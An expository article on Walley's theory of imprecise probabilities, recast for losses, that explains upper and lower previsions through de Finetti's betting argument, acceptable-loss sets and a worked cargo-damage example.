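# Upper and lower previsions as certainty equivalents for uncertain losses in Walley's framework

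## Why would anyone price an uncertain loss with two numbers?

Theories of imprecise probability express a person's uncertainty with a range of numbers, where ordinary probability theory uses one. The statistician Peter Walley set out the best-known of these theories in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In Walley's theory, a person puts two prices on anything whose value depends on facts she does not yet know. For a loss, the higher price, called the upper prevision, is roughly the smallest compensation for which she would take the loss on. The lower price, called the lower prevision, is roughly the most she would pay to be rid of it. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, restate the theory for losses and describe the upper prevision as a "certainty equivalent", a term from ordinary decision theory, where an uncertain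 loss has only one.

### The ordinary case

A traveller hires a car for a week. The car will come back either unmarked or with a dent, and the hire company charges €400 for a dent. Each way things could turn out is a state, and the possibility space is the set of all states, exactly one of which is true. An uncertain loss is a function X that gives the loss in every state, here 0 or 400. A negative loss is a gain. The function must be bounded, which means that some fixed figure limits what the person can lose or gain. Walley calls such a function a "gamble", even when the person, like the traveller, has not placed a bet.

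Suppose she knows from the company's records that one hire in twenty ends with a dent. The expectation of her loss weights the loss in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

19/20 × 0 + 1/20 × 400 = 20.

The certainty equivalent is the certain loss that she finds exactly as bad as the uncertain one. If she would buy a damage waiver at any price under €32 and refuse it at any price over €32, her certainty equivalent is €32.

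Her figure is €12 above the expectation, although she has no doubt about the probability. The €12 comes from her attitude to money, or to risk. Walley wants his prices to reflect what a person knows and does not know about the states, so he first has to remove the effect of attitudes to money.

### A scale on which losses add up

He does this by stating every loss on a linear utility scale, where twice the amount is always twice as good or as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) splits this into two assumptions, that the person values each additional unit equally and that she does not care about risk as such.

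Doubling a monetary loss makes it about twice as bad only when the stakes are small. Wheeler (2021), in *Discounting Desirable Gambles*, cites the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who held that the value of a change x to someone with wealth w is proportional to ln((w + x)/w). On that formula, losing 2 per cent of one's wealth is about 2.01 times as bad as losing 1 per cent, but losing 80 per cent is about 3.15 times as bad as losing 40 per cent.

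Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, points out that a person might accept a bet in dollars and refuse the same bet in thousands of dollars, or accept each of two bets alone and refuse the pair. His theory multiplies and adds bets freely, so it needs units in which neither happens. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, uses euros, but only after giving Jack, the contestant in the survey's main example, €50,000 of winnings before offering him further prizes of €5,000 or €10,000. Euros are still a slightly rough fit, because if the winnings were all Jack had, Bernoulli's formula would make the larger prize worth about 1.91 times the smaller rather than twice as much.

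Walley's own solution is to express losses in lottery tickets. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize, drawn independently of the loss in question, a person who holds 500 tickets has a 0.50 chance of winning. A loss of 30 units means she hands back 30 tickets, which lowers her chance to 0.47. A loss of 90 would instead lower it from 0.50 to 0.41. The second drop is three times the first, whether she is rich or poor.

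Wheeler objects that the device assumes a known probability for the draw and then only restates the linearity it was meant to justify. I think he is partly right.

Using tickets still requires the holder to care about chances in proportion to their size, which isn't true of someone who dreads parting with her last few tickets more than her first few. But the tickets remove the influence of wealth, which is the part of the problem that Bernoulli's formula describes.

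### De Finetti's single price

When the scale is linear and the probabilities are known, the certainty equivalent of a loss is its expectation. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti instead started with the price a person would name and derived the probabilities from it.

De Finetti asks a person to name a fair price μ for an uncertain quantity, knowing that she must then trade at μ on whichever side, and in whatever multiple, an opponent picks. If the quantity is a loss X, the opponent may make her take on X in return for μ, or pay μ to hand X over. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* gives the standard illustration, a contract that pays €1 if some statement is true. A person whose degree of belief in the statement is 0.7 must buy or sell the contract at 70 cents, whichever the opponent demands.

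Because a person must buy or sell at the fair prices she names, an opponent can exploit inconsistent ones. Suppose she names 70 cents for a contract that pays €1 if it rains tomorrow and 50 cents for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. An opponent sells her both for €1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. De Finetti showed that a person's fair prices avoid every sure loss of this kind if and only if they obey the axioms of probability (in the version that requires additivity only for finitely many events at a time). He called the fair price a "prevision", and Walley adopted the term.

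The whole calculus of probability follows from one demand, that a person should always have the same rate for betting on an event as for betting against it. Walley praises this approach for its clear meaning and consistency, but he rejects the demand, which he calls the "dogma of precision".

### Two coins

Suppose someone must price a loss of 100 units that occurs if a coin lands tails. She has watched the first coin land thousands of times, about half of them heads, so 50 is easy to defend. The second coin comes from a stranger's pocket. She has never seen it tossed, and it may be biased either way, to any degree. Symmetry suggests 50 again. De Finetti's rule then requires her to treat the two coins alike. With either one, she must take on the loss if she is paid 51, and she must pay 49 to get rid of it. She has grounds for both commitments with the first coin, but with the second her only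 grounds are that a coin has two sides.

Walley lets her name two prices for the second coin. She might ask for at least 70 to take on the loss and pay no more than 30 to be rid of it. At prices between 30 and 70, she has not committed to either trade. She can still name 50 as both prices for the first coin, so de Finetti's theory is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

A single price is harder to justify in Walley's own example than in the coin example. He imagines producing an urn of coloured balls, with no further information, and asks for the precise probability that the first ball drawn will be red. Symmetry is little help here because nobody has said how many colours there are.

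A wide gap between someone's two prices does not always reflect ignorance about the coin. The stranger offering the bet may know something, so even someone with a precise probability could sensibly be cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument of this kind from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, about people's preference for bets with known odds. Even without the stranger, though, the person would have no better reason to name 50.

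### Smith, Williams and Walley

In 1961, the statistician Cedric Smith proposed using two prices for bets on events. As Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) describe in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, a person bets on an event at any price below her lower probability, bets against it at any price above her upper probability, and may decline to bet at prices in between.

De Finetti was not persuaded by Smith's paper, and in 1962 he and the American statistician Leonard Savage replied with a comparison. If we know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, we can put upper and lower limits on its area, but the area is still a definite number that we lack the information to calculate. In their view, a person who can offer only an interval likewise lacks information about her own opinion, because she has not yet thought it through.

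Walley has a comparison too. We might date Aristotle's lifetime to between 400 and 300 BC, and we might be able to narrow those limits, but never to a single instant, because a lifetime isn't one. Neither comparison settles the dispute. A triangle has an area before anyone measures it, but the two sides disagree about whether the person has a fair price for the strange coin before anyone asks her for one. De Finetti's side holds that only limited powers of calculation and introspection keep her from a precise answer. Walley's side holds that even a perfect reasoner might not have one with such thin evidence.

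In a 1975 research report at the University of Sussex, Peter Williams extended the two prices from events to uncertain quantities in general, including quantities conditional on an event. Few people saw the report, and a journal published a revised version only in 2007. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2009) finds several of the theory's fundamental results in early form in the report. Walley's 1991 book then developed the theory at length, with rules for consistency, extending a few judgements to further quantities, and learning from new information.

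### From rewards to losses

Walley writes about uncertain rewards, so a positive number in his book is a gain, while here it is a loss. His reward Y corresponds to the loss X = −Y, and his terms translate as follows.

| | Walley's reward Y | The loss X = −Y |
|---|---|---|
| A positive value means | a gain | a loss |
| Taking it on | highest buying price: lower prevision of Y | smallest compensation demanded: upper prevision of X |
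| Handing it over | lowest selling price: upper prevision of Y | largest payment to be rid of it: lower prevision of X |
| Conversion | lower prevision of Y | minus the upper prevision of X |

"Highest" and "smallest" are slightly imprecise. As Miranda explains, the person commits herself at every price short of the limit, but the theory does not specify what she does at the limit.

In Miranda's example, a contestant named Jack will draw a ball from an urn. The ball is worth €10,000 if green and €5,000 if red, and he knows only that the urn holds no other colours. If he is cautious, he will pay up to €5,000 for the draw, since every ball might be red. Once he has drawn, but before he looks, he will not sell for less than €10,000, since every ball might be green. The buying price of €5,000 is the lower prevision of the reward. Written as a loss, the same draw has the values −10,000 and −5,000,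 and its upper prevision is −5,000. Jack's "smallest compensation" for taking it on is therefore negative, meaning that he pays.

Readers of Walley will therefore find the roles reversed. He builds his theory mainly on the lower prevision, the most a person would pay for an uncertain reward, which caution reduces. For a loss, the corresponding price is the upper prevision, and a cautious person charges more to take the loss on. The two approaches are equivalent, because the upper prevision of a loss is minus the lower prevision of the same amount treated as a reward with its sign changed. Pelessoni and Vicig note that Williams wrote his original definition in terms of upper previsions.

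### A cargo at sea

Some critics complain that setting two prices requires twice as much precision as setting one. Walley answers that the two numbers can be just rough limits, and that a person can reach them from judgements that involve hardly any numbers, as in the following case.

A ship is carrying a cargo, which will arrive with no damage, minor damage or severe damage. Those three states make up the possibility space. On a linear utility scale the owner's loss is 0, 30 or 90 units respectively, or X = (0, 30, 90) for short. The owner has no useful records for this ship or this route, and is prepared to make only three judgements:

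1. The probability of no damage is at most 1/2.
2. No damage is at least as probable as minor damage.
3. Minor damage is at least as probable as severe damage.

*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) describes a football match in which the home team wins with probability at most 1/2, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a defeat. The example here has the same structure, with no damage, minor damage and severe damage in place of the win, draw and defeat.

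Many sets of probabilities agree with all three of the owner's judgements, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three states in order, or 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. De Finetti would have the owner think harder and settle on one set. There are also mechanical rules for choosing. Walley considers the most popular one, which takes the set with the greatest entropy, roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly. This rule gives each result of the football match a probability of one third. It would do the same for the three states of the cargo, whether the owner had made these three judgements or none at all.

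## How does the upper prevision follow from the losses a person would accept?

The maximum-entropy rule assigns equal probabilities, so the cargo's expected loss is (0 + 30 + 90)/3 = 40 units. Walley's theory also gives 40 when the owner has made the three judgements, but 90 when the owner has made none. Both prices follow from the uncertain losses that the owner is willing to take on.

### Acceptable losses

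Let D be the set of all losses that a person accepts. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012) describes acceptance as a commitment to bear the loss for the true state once that state has been determined.

If a loss is outside D, she hasn't necessarily decided to turn it down. Quaeghebeur and colleagues let her either reject such a loss, which means she considers it unreasonable to accept, or leave it unresolved, perhaps because she knows too little.

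Fröhlich and Williamson place four conditions on D:

1. Sure gains: if sup X < 0, then X is in D.
2. Sure losses: if inf X > 0, then X is not in D.
3. Scaling: if X is in D and λ is a positive number, then λX is in D.
4. Addition: if X and Y are in D, then X + Y is in D.

The supremum, sup X, is the smallest number that X never exceeds, and the infimum, inf X, is the largest number that X never falls below. The cargo has three states, so its supremum and infimum are the largest and smallest of three losses, 90 and 0.

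The conditions on sure gains and sure losses require no opinion about which state is true. The cargo's owner accepts anything that leaves her better off by at least some fixed amount in every state, and rejects anything that leaves her worse off by at least some fixed amount in every state. Walley uses a slightly stronger version, in which she also accepts any loss that never costs her anything and brings a gain in at least one state. An example is (0, 0, −1), a free ticket that pays her 1 unit if the damage is severe. Under Fröhlich and Williamson's conditions, she may decline the ticket. Both versions give the same prices, because both require her to accept the ticket once a fixed gain, however small, is added in every state.

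Because of scaling, the size of the stake doesn't affect whether the owner accepts a loss. Suppose the owner accepts (−1, 1, 0), a gain of 1 unit if there is no damage and a loss of 1 unit if there is minor damage. Then the owner must also accept (−1000, 1000, 0). De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, justify this by saying that multiplying by λ just reflects a change in the utility scale. This justification skips a step, because renaming the units leaves the stake the same, whereas here the stake grows by a factor of a thousand. The owner can treat the two changes alike only if the scale is linear.

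Addition means that a person can consider losses one at a time. If the owner accepts (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), the owner must also accept their sum, (−1, 0, 1). In terms of probability, an owner who thinks no damage is at least as probable as minor damage, and minor damage is at least as probable as severe damage, must also think no damage is at least as probable as severe damage.

The scaling and addition conditions are unrealistic for large sums of money. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, keep the requirements about gains and losses but replace these two conditions with a more general rule, a "closure operator", which determines what further losses a person must accept once she has accepted some. In one of their examples, the rule converts money into utility, adds the utilities and converts the total back into money. In another, she must accept only whatever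 is at least as good in every state as something she already accepts. They show that their theory can accommodate the choices in the Allais paradox, which conflict with maximising expected utility.

When there are infinitely many states, Walley adds a fifth condition, conglomerability. Suppose we divide the states into groups and, for each group, a person accepts X on the understanding that the deal is off if the true state lies outside that group. Conglomerability then requires her to accept X outright. This already follows from addition when there are finitely many groups, because X is the sum of the separate deals, but it does not follow when there are infinitely many. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, report that de Finetti refused to treat conglomerability as a requirement of rationality. The dispute does not affect the cargo example,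 which has only three states.

### From acceptable losses to a price

If the person takes on X and receives α units whatever happens, her net loss is X − α. Her upper prevision, written P̄(X), is the infimum of the amounts that make this net loss acceptable:

P̄(X) = inf{α : X − α ∈ D}.

Someone may pay a person α to take on X, as a customer pays an insurer. Or she may already face a certain loss of α, such as a bill, which someone offers to pay if she takes on X instead. In each state, her position changes by the same amount either way. So the smallest compensation she would demand for X is also the smallest certain loss she would exchange for X. Fröhlich and Williamson call this number the certainty equivalent of X because of this exchange.

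The two readings agree only when losses are measured on a linear scale, so that each further unit matters equally to the person. Someone who minds each further unit more when she has already lost a lot might take on the cargo's uncertain loss in place of a bill of 40, yet refuse to take it on for a payment of 40.

When there are only two states, such as a coin landing heads or tails, D can be drawn on a graph with the loss on heads measured to the right and the loss on tails measured upwards. The sure gains fill the lower-left quarter. A loss of 100 units if the coin lands tails is the point (0, 100). Subtracting α from this loss moves the point diagonally down and to the left, and the upper prevision is the value of α at which the point reaches D.

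The fewer losses the person accepts, the further the point must move to reach D. For the coin with thousands of recorded tosses, D is the half of the plane where the two coordinates sum to less than zero, and the point reaches its edge at α = 50. For the stranger's coin, which she priced at 70 and 30, D is a narrower wedge with edges through (−70, 30) and (30, −70), and the point reaches it at α = 70. If she accepted only sure gains, D would be the lower-left quarter of the plane and α would have to be 100.

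### Why the number exists

The infimum exists because of the conditions on sure gains and sure losses. If α is greater than sup X, then X − α is a sure gain and therefore in D. If α is less than inf X, then X − α is a sure loss and therefore not in D. So some amounts are sufficient, and none of them lies below inf X. Any non-empty set of real numbers with a lower bound has an infimum, so P̄(X) exists, and

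inf X ≤ P̄(X) ≤ sup X.

The theory requires losses to be bounded here, because if X had no upper limit, no payment would be sure to cover it.

Once an amount α is sufficient, any larger amount β is sufficient too. To see this, write

X − β = (X − α) + (α − β).

X − α is in D by assumption, and α − β is a negative constant, which is a sure gain. By addition, X − β is in D. Every amount above P̄(X) is therefore sufficient, and no amount below it is. The proof does not show whether P̄(X) itself is sufficient.

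### The price of the cargo

To find the price of the cargo, we first have to turn the owner's judgements into acceptable losses. Each one becomes a bet at even odds:

- The probability of no damage is at most 1/2, so the owner accepts G1 = (1/2, −1/2, −1/2), which costs half a unit if there is no damage and gains half a unit otherwise.
- No damage is at least as probable as minor damage, so the owner accepts G2 = (−1, 1, 0).
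- Minor damage is at least as probable as severe damage, so the owner accepts G3 = (0, −1, 1).

Walley makes the same translation for the football match. Let D contain only G1, G2, G3 and whatever else the conditions then require the owner to accept. Walley calls this step natural extension.

A payment of 40 is enough, because taking on the cargo for 40 has exactly the same result in every state as 40 copies of G2 together with 50 copies of G3:

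| | No damage | Minor damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × G2 | −40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 × G3 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Total | −40 | −10 | 50 |
| X − 40 | −40 | −10 | 50 |

By scaling, the owner accepts 40·G2 and 50·G3, and by addition the owner accepts their sum.

It remains to show that no smaller payment is enough. If each state has probability 1/3, the expectation of G1 is −1/6, and the expectations of G2 and G3 are both 0. A sure gain has a negative expectation. Every loss in D is a sum of positive multiples of such losses, so none has a positive expectation. But the expectation of X − α is 40 − α, which is positive for any α below 40. So X − α is not in D for those α, and P̄(X) = 40.

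Equal probabilities are only a test in this argument, and the owner need not believe in them. The owner has not ruled out taking less than 40. An owner who makes the same three judgements and also settles on probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects a loss of 27 and will take on the cargo for 35, but the three judgements alone do not commit anyone to accepting that price.

The price of 40 depends on G2 and G3 but not on G1. G1 limits the probability of no damage, so it affects the lower prevision but cannot reduce this price.

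Dropping either of the other judgements raises the price. Without the judgement behind G2, the owner needs 60. For any α above 60, X − α is the sum of 30·G3 and a sure gain, so it is acceptable. Nothing below 60 is enough, because probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 give the cargo an expected loss of 60 and give neither G1 nor G3 a positive expectation. Without the judgement behind G3, the price rises to 90, because the other two judgements do not rule out that severe damage is certain.

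### Total ignorance

An owner who has made no judgements also has a price of 90. De Cooman and Miranda model complete ignorance with the smallest possible D, which contains only losses that can never cost the person anything. X − α is in this set only if α is at least as large as the worst loss. The upper prevision of any X is therefore sup X, and this rule is called the vacuous prevision.

The vacuous prevision is extremely cautious. An owner with no evidence against severe damage demands as much compensation for the cargo as for a certain loss of 90, even though the cargo may arrive intact. Real owners are rarely so ignorant. If an owner judges only that minor damage is at least as probable as severe damage, the price falls by 30 units.

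### Rules for combining prices

Four useful rules follow from the definition. The first concerns a fixed amount c that the person will lose in every state on top of X. Her price rises by exactly c:

P̄(X + c) = P̄(X) + c.

This property is translation equivariance, and its proof uses none of the conditions on D. The loss X + c − α equals X − (α − c), so α is sufficient for X + c exactly when α − c is sufficient for X. If the cargo's owner must also pay a harbour fee of 5 units, the upper prevision rises from 40 to 45.

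Positive homogeneity means that P̄(λX) = λP̄(X) for any positive λ. Since λX − α = λ(X − α/λ), scaling implies that λX − α is in D exactly when X − α/λ is. The sufficient amounts for λX are therefore λ times those for X. For example, ten identical shares in the cargo have ten times the upper prevision of one share.

Subadditivity says that the price of two losses together is never more than the sum of their separate prices:

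P̄(X + Y) ≤ P̄(X) + P̄(Y).

Suppose α is sufficient for X and β is sufficient for Y. Then X − α and Y − β are both in D, and so is their sum, (X + Y) − (α + β), because D is closed under addition. So α + β is sufficient for X + Y. We can choose α and β as close as we like to P̄(X) and P̄(Y), so P̄(X + Y) cannot exceed P̄(X) + P̄(Y).

The inequality is often strict. Suppose one insurer covers only minor damage to the cargo, a loss of (0, 30, 0), and another covers only severe damage, a loss of (0, 0, 90). If both share the owner's three judgements, their upper previsions are 15 and 30, because

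(0, 30, 0) − 15 = 30·G1 + 30·G2,

(0, 0, 90) − 30 = 30·G2 + 60·G3,

and tests like the one above rule out anything lower. Together they charge 45, while a single insurer with the same judgements would cover both kinds of damage for 40. The price of 15 allows for a probability of 1/2 for minor damage, but severe damage would then have a probability of 0. The price of 30 allows for a probability of 1/3 for severe damage, and then minor damage also has a probability of 1/3. The two worst cases cannot both be true, so one insurer does not have to charge for both. The example also shows that the maximum-entropy rule can fall short of the upper prevision. With equal probabilities, the expected loss from minor damage alone is only 10.

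Subadditivity also limits the prices of someone whose evidence does not distinguish between the faces of a die. De Cooman and Miranda work through this case for rewards. For losses, suppose that, for each face, she assigns the same upper prevision q to losing 1 unit if that face comes up. The six losses add up to a certain loss of 1, so 6q must be at least 1. She can treat the faces alike with any q from 1/6 to 1. Someone who believes that the die is fair will choose 1/6, and someone who knows nothing about it will choose 1. In de Finetti's theory, the six prices must add up to exactly 1, so both people have to choose 1/6.

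Monotonicity, the last of the four rules, is that if X is no greater than Y in any state, then P̄(X) ≤ P̄(Y). Suppose α is sufficient for Y, and let ε be any positive number. Then

X − (α + ε) = (Y − α) + (X − Y − ε).

Y − α is in D. X − Y is never positive, so X − Y − ε is a sure gain, and the sum of the two, X − α − ε, is also in D. The person therefore needs at most ε more to accept X than to accept Y, and ε can be as small as we like.

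These proofs also show which properties depend on the linear scale. Suppose we drop the scaling and addition requirements and require only that a person accept any loss at least as good in every state as one she already accepts. The infimum still exists, and translation equivariance and monotonicity still hold. But positive homogeneity and subadditivity can fail, so the sum of the prices of a bundle's parts is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the price of the bundle.

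### The boundary of D

Whether the owner would take on the cargo for exactly 40 depends on how firm the judgements are. If the owner thinks one event more probable than another, Walley takes this to mean accepting an even bet on it against the other. If the owner thinks it only at least as probable, Walley requires acceptance only when the bet comes with some extra gain, however small, in every state. The calculation above treated G2 and G3 as acceptable without any extra, which fits the firmer judgement. With the weaker one, the owner accepts G2 − ε and G3 − ε for every positive ε, and

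40(G2 − ε) + 50(G3 − ε) = X − 40 − 90ε.

Every payment above 40 is still enough, but 40 itself no longer is. With equal probabilities, every loss in D now has a negative expectation, while X − 40 has expectation zero. The upper prevision is 40 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the owner's prices which kind of judgement the owner made.

Upper previsions determine which losses are in D, except for losses whose upper prevision is exactly 0, which form the boundary of D. If X is in D, a payment of 0 is sufficient, so P̄(X) ≤ 0. If P̄(X) < 0, then 0 is above the infimum of the sufficient payments, so 0 is itself sufficient and X is in D.

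Fröhlich and Williamson include the whole boundary in the set of acceptable losses, so that D = {X : P̄(X) ≤ 0}. This set satisfies all four conditions. It also gives back the same prices, because P̄(X − α) ≤ 0 exactly when α ≥ P̄(X). Miranda calls the losses in such a set "almost-desirable", since the person is committed to accepting them only when someone adds a small gain. Including the boundary has an odd consequence when a state has probability zero. An owner who is sure that there will be no severe damage has an upper prevision of 0 for the loss (0, 0, 1), so the loss counts as acceptable, although the owner could lose from it and could never gain.

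Zaffalon and Miranda also describe the opposite convention, strict desirability, which excludes boundary losses from D unless they can never be positive. Under either convention, D and the upper prevision determine each other, but D can no longer record differences in which boundary losses people accept.

Zaffalon and Miranda give an example of two people who have the same price for every loss but accept different losses. Both are betting on a fair coin, and both accept any loss whose values on heads and tails add up to less than zero. One of them also accepts bets at even odds, provided that she wins on tails, such as a bet that loses her 1 unit on heads and gains her 1 unit on tails.

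With a single toss, this is only a way of breaking ties. The boundary can matter much more when people learn something new, as another of Walley's examples shows. Someone tosses a fair coin and then produces a second result, which is also equally likely to be heads or tails but may depend on the first in any way. For instance, it may always match the first or always be the opposite. Alice and Bob agree on all their prices, including an upper prevision of 1/2 for losing 1 unit if both results are heads. But Alice also accepts a bet that gains 2 units on two heads, loses 1 unit on two tails and is off if the results differ, while Bob has not committed himself to it. The upper prevision of the bet's loss is 0, because the results may be certain to differ.

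Now they learn that the results match. Alice has already accepted a range of such bets, which together commit her to treating two heads and two tails as equally probable, so her upper prevision for the loss on two heads is still 1/2. Bob has no such commitments, and his rises to 1.

Walley grants that the difference may be negligible before the news arrives, but he points out that people often have no evidence that an event will occur without being sure that it won't. For the cargo, severe damage is the only such event, since the owner's judgements allow it a probability of 0. If severe damage occurs, the owner knows that the loss is 90, so there is no uncertain loss left to price.

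## How is the lower prevision obtained from the upper one?

The upper prevision of 40 is what the owner would charge to take on the cargo's loss. If the ship has already sailed, the owner bears that loss anyway and may want to know how much to pay an insurer to take it over. The most the owner would pay is the lower prevision, which follows from the same three judgements.

### Two changes of sign

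Fröhlich and Williamson define the lower prevision of X, written P̲(X), as minus the upper prevision of −X. The loss −X has the opposite sign to X in every state. For the cargo it is (0, −30, −90), a contract that pays its holder 30 units after minor damage and 90 after severe damage. Putting −X into the definition of the upper prevision gives

P̲(X) = −P̄(−X)

= −inf{α : −X − α ∈ D}

= sup{−α : −X − α ∈ D}

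= sup{α : α − X ∈ D}.

The third line holds because minus the infimum of a set is the supremum of the set obtained by changing the sign of every number in it. The last line just renames −α as α. This relation between the two previsions is called conjugacy. It follows from the definition alone, so it holds whatever conditions we place on D.

If a person pays α for someone else to take on her uncertain loss X, her net loss from the exchange is α − X. P̲(X) is therefore the largest certain loss she would accept to be rid of X, like the highest premium she would pay for full insurance.

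### The premium for the cargo

If the owner insures the cargo for 15, her position changes by 15 − X. This is at least as good in every state as 30 copies of G1, the even bet that she accepts because she thinks the probability of no damage is at most 1/2:

| | No damage | Minor damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × G1 | 15 | −15 | −15 |
| 15 − X | 15 | −15 | −75 |

The two rows differ only after severe damage, when the insurance leaves her 60 units better off than the bets would. Insurance at any premium below 15 therefore equals 30·G1 plus a sure gain, so she accepts it.

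Her judgements do not commit her to any premium above 15. Suppose the three states have probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Then G1 and G2 have expectation 0 and G3 has expectation −1/2, so nothing in D has a positive expectation. But α − X has expectation α − 15, which is positive for any α above 15, so α − X is not in D for any such α. Hence P̲(X) = 15, and the owner's interval runs from 15 to 40.

The lower prevision of 15 comes from G1 alone, which did not affect the upper prevision of 40. Without G1, the owner's other judgements would be consistent with the cargo being certain to arrive intact, so the lower prevision would be 0. An owner with no judgements also has a lower prevision of 0, because −sup(−X) = inf X, and her interval runs from 0 to 90.

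Conjugacy also converts the rules for combining upper previsions into rules for lower ones. Adding a fixed amount to the loss, or multiplying the loss by a positive number, has the same effect on both prices. Subadditivity, however, changes direction:

P̲(X + Y) ≥ P̲(X) + P̲(Y).

Suppose one insurer offers to cover only minor damage and another only severe damage. The owner would pay up to 7.5 for the first policy, because

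7.5 − (0, 30, 0) = 15·G1 + 15·G3,

and a test with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 rules out anything higher. For the second she would commit herself to paying nothing, since her judgements allow severe damage to have a probability of 0. Yet she would pay up to 15 for a single policy that covers both. Minor damage can have a probability as low as 1/4 only if severe damage has a probability of 1/4 too, so the cases in which each policy is worth least cannot both be true.

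### Does it matter who already bears the loss?

Reading P̲(X) as a price for insurance assumes that handing over X is the same transaction as taking on −X. The argument is that both change the person's position by −X in every state, before any payment. The equivalent claim for rewards is that selling something for a price is the same as buying its negative for minus that price. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008), in *Exchangeable Lower Previsions*, derive conjugacy from this claim in one sentence. Miranda writes more cautiously that "it may be argued" that a person should accept the two transactions under the same conditions.

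Maaß (2005), in *On Coherent Variability Measures and Conditioning*, argues that taking on −X leaves someone who already bears X with no uncertainty, but leaves anyone else with a bet. The cargo's owner is safe after buying the policy, while a stranger who buys it is gambling that the ship will meet bad weather.

Maaß traces the problem to an ambiguity in D, which could contain either the losses a person is willing to add to what she has or the total positions she is content to be in. His example, restated for losses, has two states and a person who knows nothing about which is true. She already faces the loss (1, −1), and someone offers her (−1.1, 0.9). Accepting would leave her with a certain gain of 0.1. But the offer alone could cost her 0.9, so it is not in her D, and on the first reading she turns it down. Maaß finds this unreasonable, because if she had started with nothing, she would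 have accepted a certain gain of 0.1 and declined (1, −1).

The example is less damaging than it looks. She has not committed to accepting a loss outside D, but she has not refused it either. Accepting the offer also reduces her gain from 1 to 0.1 if the second state is true, and someone who knows nothing about the states has no grounds for thinking that state unlikely.

Maaß nevertheless adopts the second reading, on which a person compares total positions by their prices. This makes a large difference to the cargo's owner. Bearing the loss is as bad for her as a certain loss of 40, so she should pay any premium up to 40 to be rid of it. The figure of 15 becomes the most that she would pay for the policy if she had no stake in the ship. In general, on Maaß's account, the price for taking on Y when she already bears X is

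P̄(X + Y) − P̄(X).

Prices then no longer grow in proportion to the stake. With Y = −X, the formula gives −40, a premium of 40 for full cover. With Y = −2X, it gives −15 − 40 = −55. She would pay only 15 more to be covered twice over because the second policy creates a new risk after the first has removed the original one.

Maaß's figure of 40 plausibly describes a cautious owner, but it depends on an extra rule, that she always prefers the position with the lower upper prevision. None of the four conditions on D implies that rule. Walley's 15 is the premium her judgements commit her to without that rule, and it applies whatever else she owns. But his reading does not allow for people who value what they already have differently from what they might acquire, a difference that often appears in measured buying and selling prices.

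### Why the lower price never exceeds the upper

Suppose someone would take on the cargo's loss for 10 and would also pay 15 to be rid of it. An opponent can make both trades with her:

| | No damage | Minor damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes on X for 10 | −10 | 20 | 80 |
| Pays 15 to hand X over | 15 | −15 | −75 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She loses 5 units whatever happens to the ship. If 10 and 15 are her upper and lower previsions, she is sure to trade only at prices slightly above 10 and slightly below 15, so her loss may be a little under 5.

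The general proof has the same form. Suppose that P̲(X) were greater than P̄(X), and choose two amounts between them, with α the smaller and β the larger. Since α is above the upper prevision, X − α is in D. Since β is below the lower prevision, β − X is in D. By addition, D also contains their sum:

(X − α) + (β − X) = β − α.

But β − α is a positive constant, which is a sure loss, and D contains no sure losses. So P̲(X) ≤ P̄(X). The bounds on the upper prevision apply to −X as well, and together these results give

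inf X ≤ P̲(X) ≤ P̄(X) ≤ sup X.

### Probabilities of events

An event A can be treated as a loss I_A, which is 1 unit if A occurs and 0 otherwise. The upper and lower previsions of this loss are the upper and lower probabilities of A. Taking on I_A in return for a payment is a bet against A, and paying to be rid of it is a bet on A.

Exactly one of A and its complement, not-A, occurs, so −I_A equals I_not-A − 1. Conjugacy and translation equivariance then give

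P̲(A) = −P̄(−I_A) = −P̄(I_not-A − 1) = 1 − P̄(not-A).

The owner's upper probability for no damage is 1/2, for example, so her lower probability for damage of some kind is also 1/2. Walley calculates the limits for the three results of the football match, and the same numbers apply to the cargo:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Minor damage | 1/4 | 1/2 |
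| Severe damage | 0 | 1/3 |
| Damage of either kind | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Fröhlich and Williamson compare this to modal logic, in which a statement is necessary exactly when its negation is not possible. On their reading, the lower probability measures the evidence that certainly favours an event, and the upper probability also counts evidence that possibly favours it. The owner's lower probability of 0 and upper probability of 1/3 for severe damage therefore mean that none of her evidence certainly favours it, though some possibly does.

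Probabilities of events carry less information than prices for arbitrary losses. If the owner announced only the figures in the table, they would be compatible with probabilities of 1/3 for no damage, 1/2 for minor damage and 1/6 for severe damage, although these contradict her judgement that no damage is at least as probable as minor damage. With those probabilities, G2 = (−1, 1, 0) has an expected loss of 1/6. Anyone working from the table alone would conclude that she needs a payment of 1/6 to take on G2, but she accepts it without payment. Walley makes this point with the football match, and it is one of his reasons for basing the theory on previsions.

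### When the two prices agree

Conjugacy does not make the upper and lower previsions of a loss equal. They are equal only if P̄(X) = −P̄(−X), a property that *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) calls self-conjugacy. If it holds for every loss, write P(X) for the common value. Subadditivity gives

P(X + Y) ≤ P(X) + P(Y),

and superadditivity, the reversed rule for lower previsions, gives

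P(X + Y) ≥ P(X) + P(Y).

So the price of a sum is exactly the sum of the prices. P is then a linear prevision.

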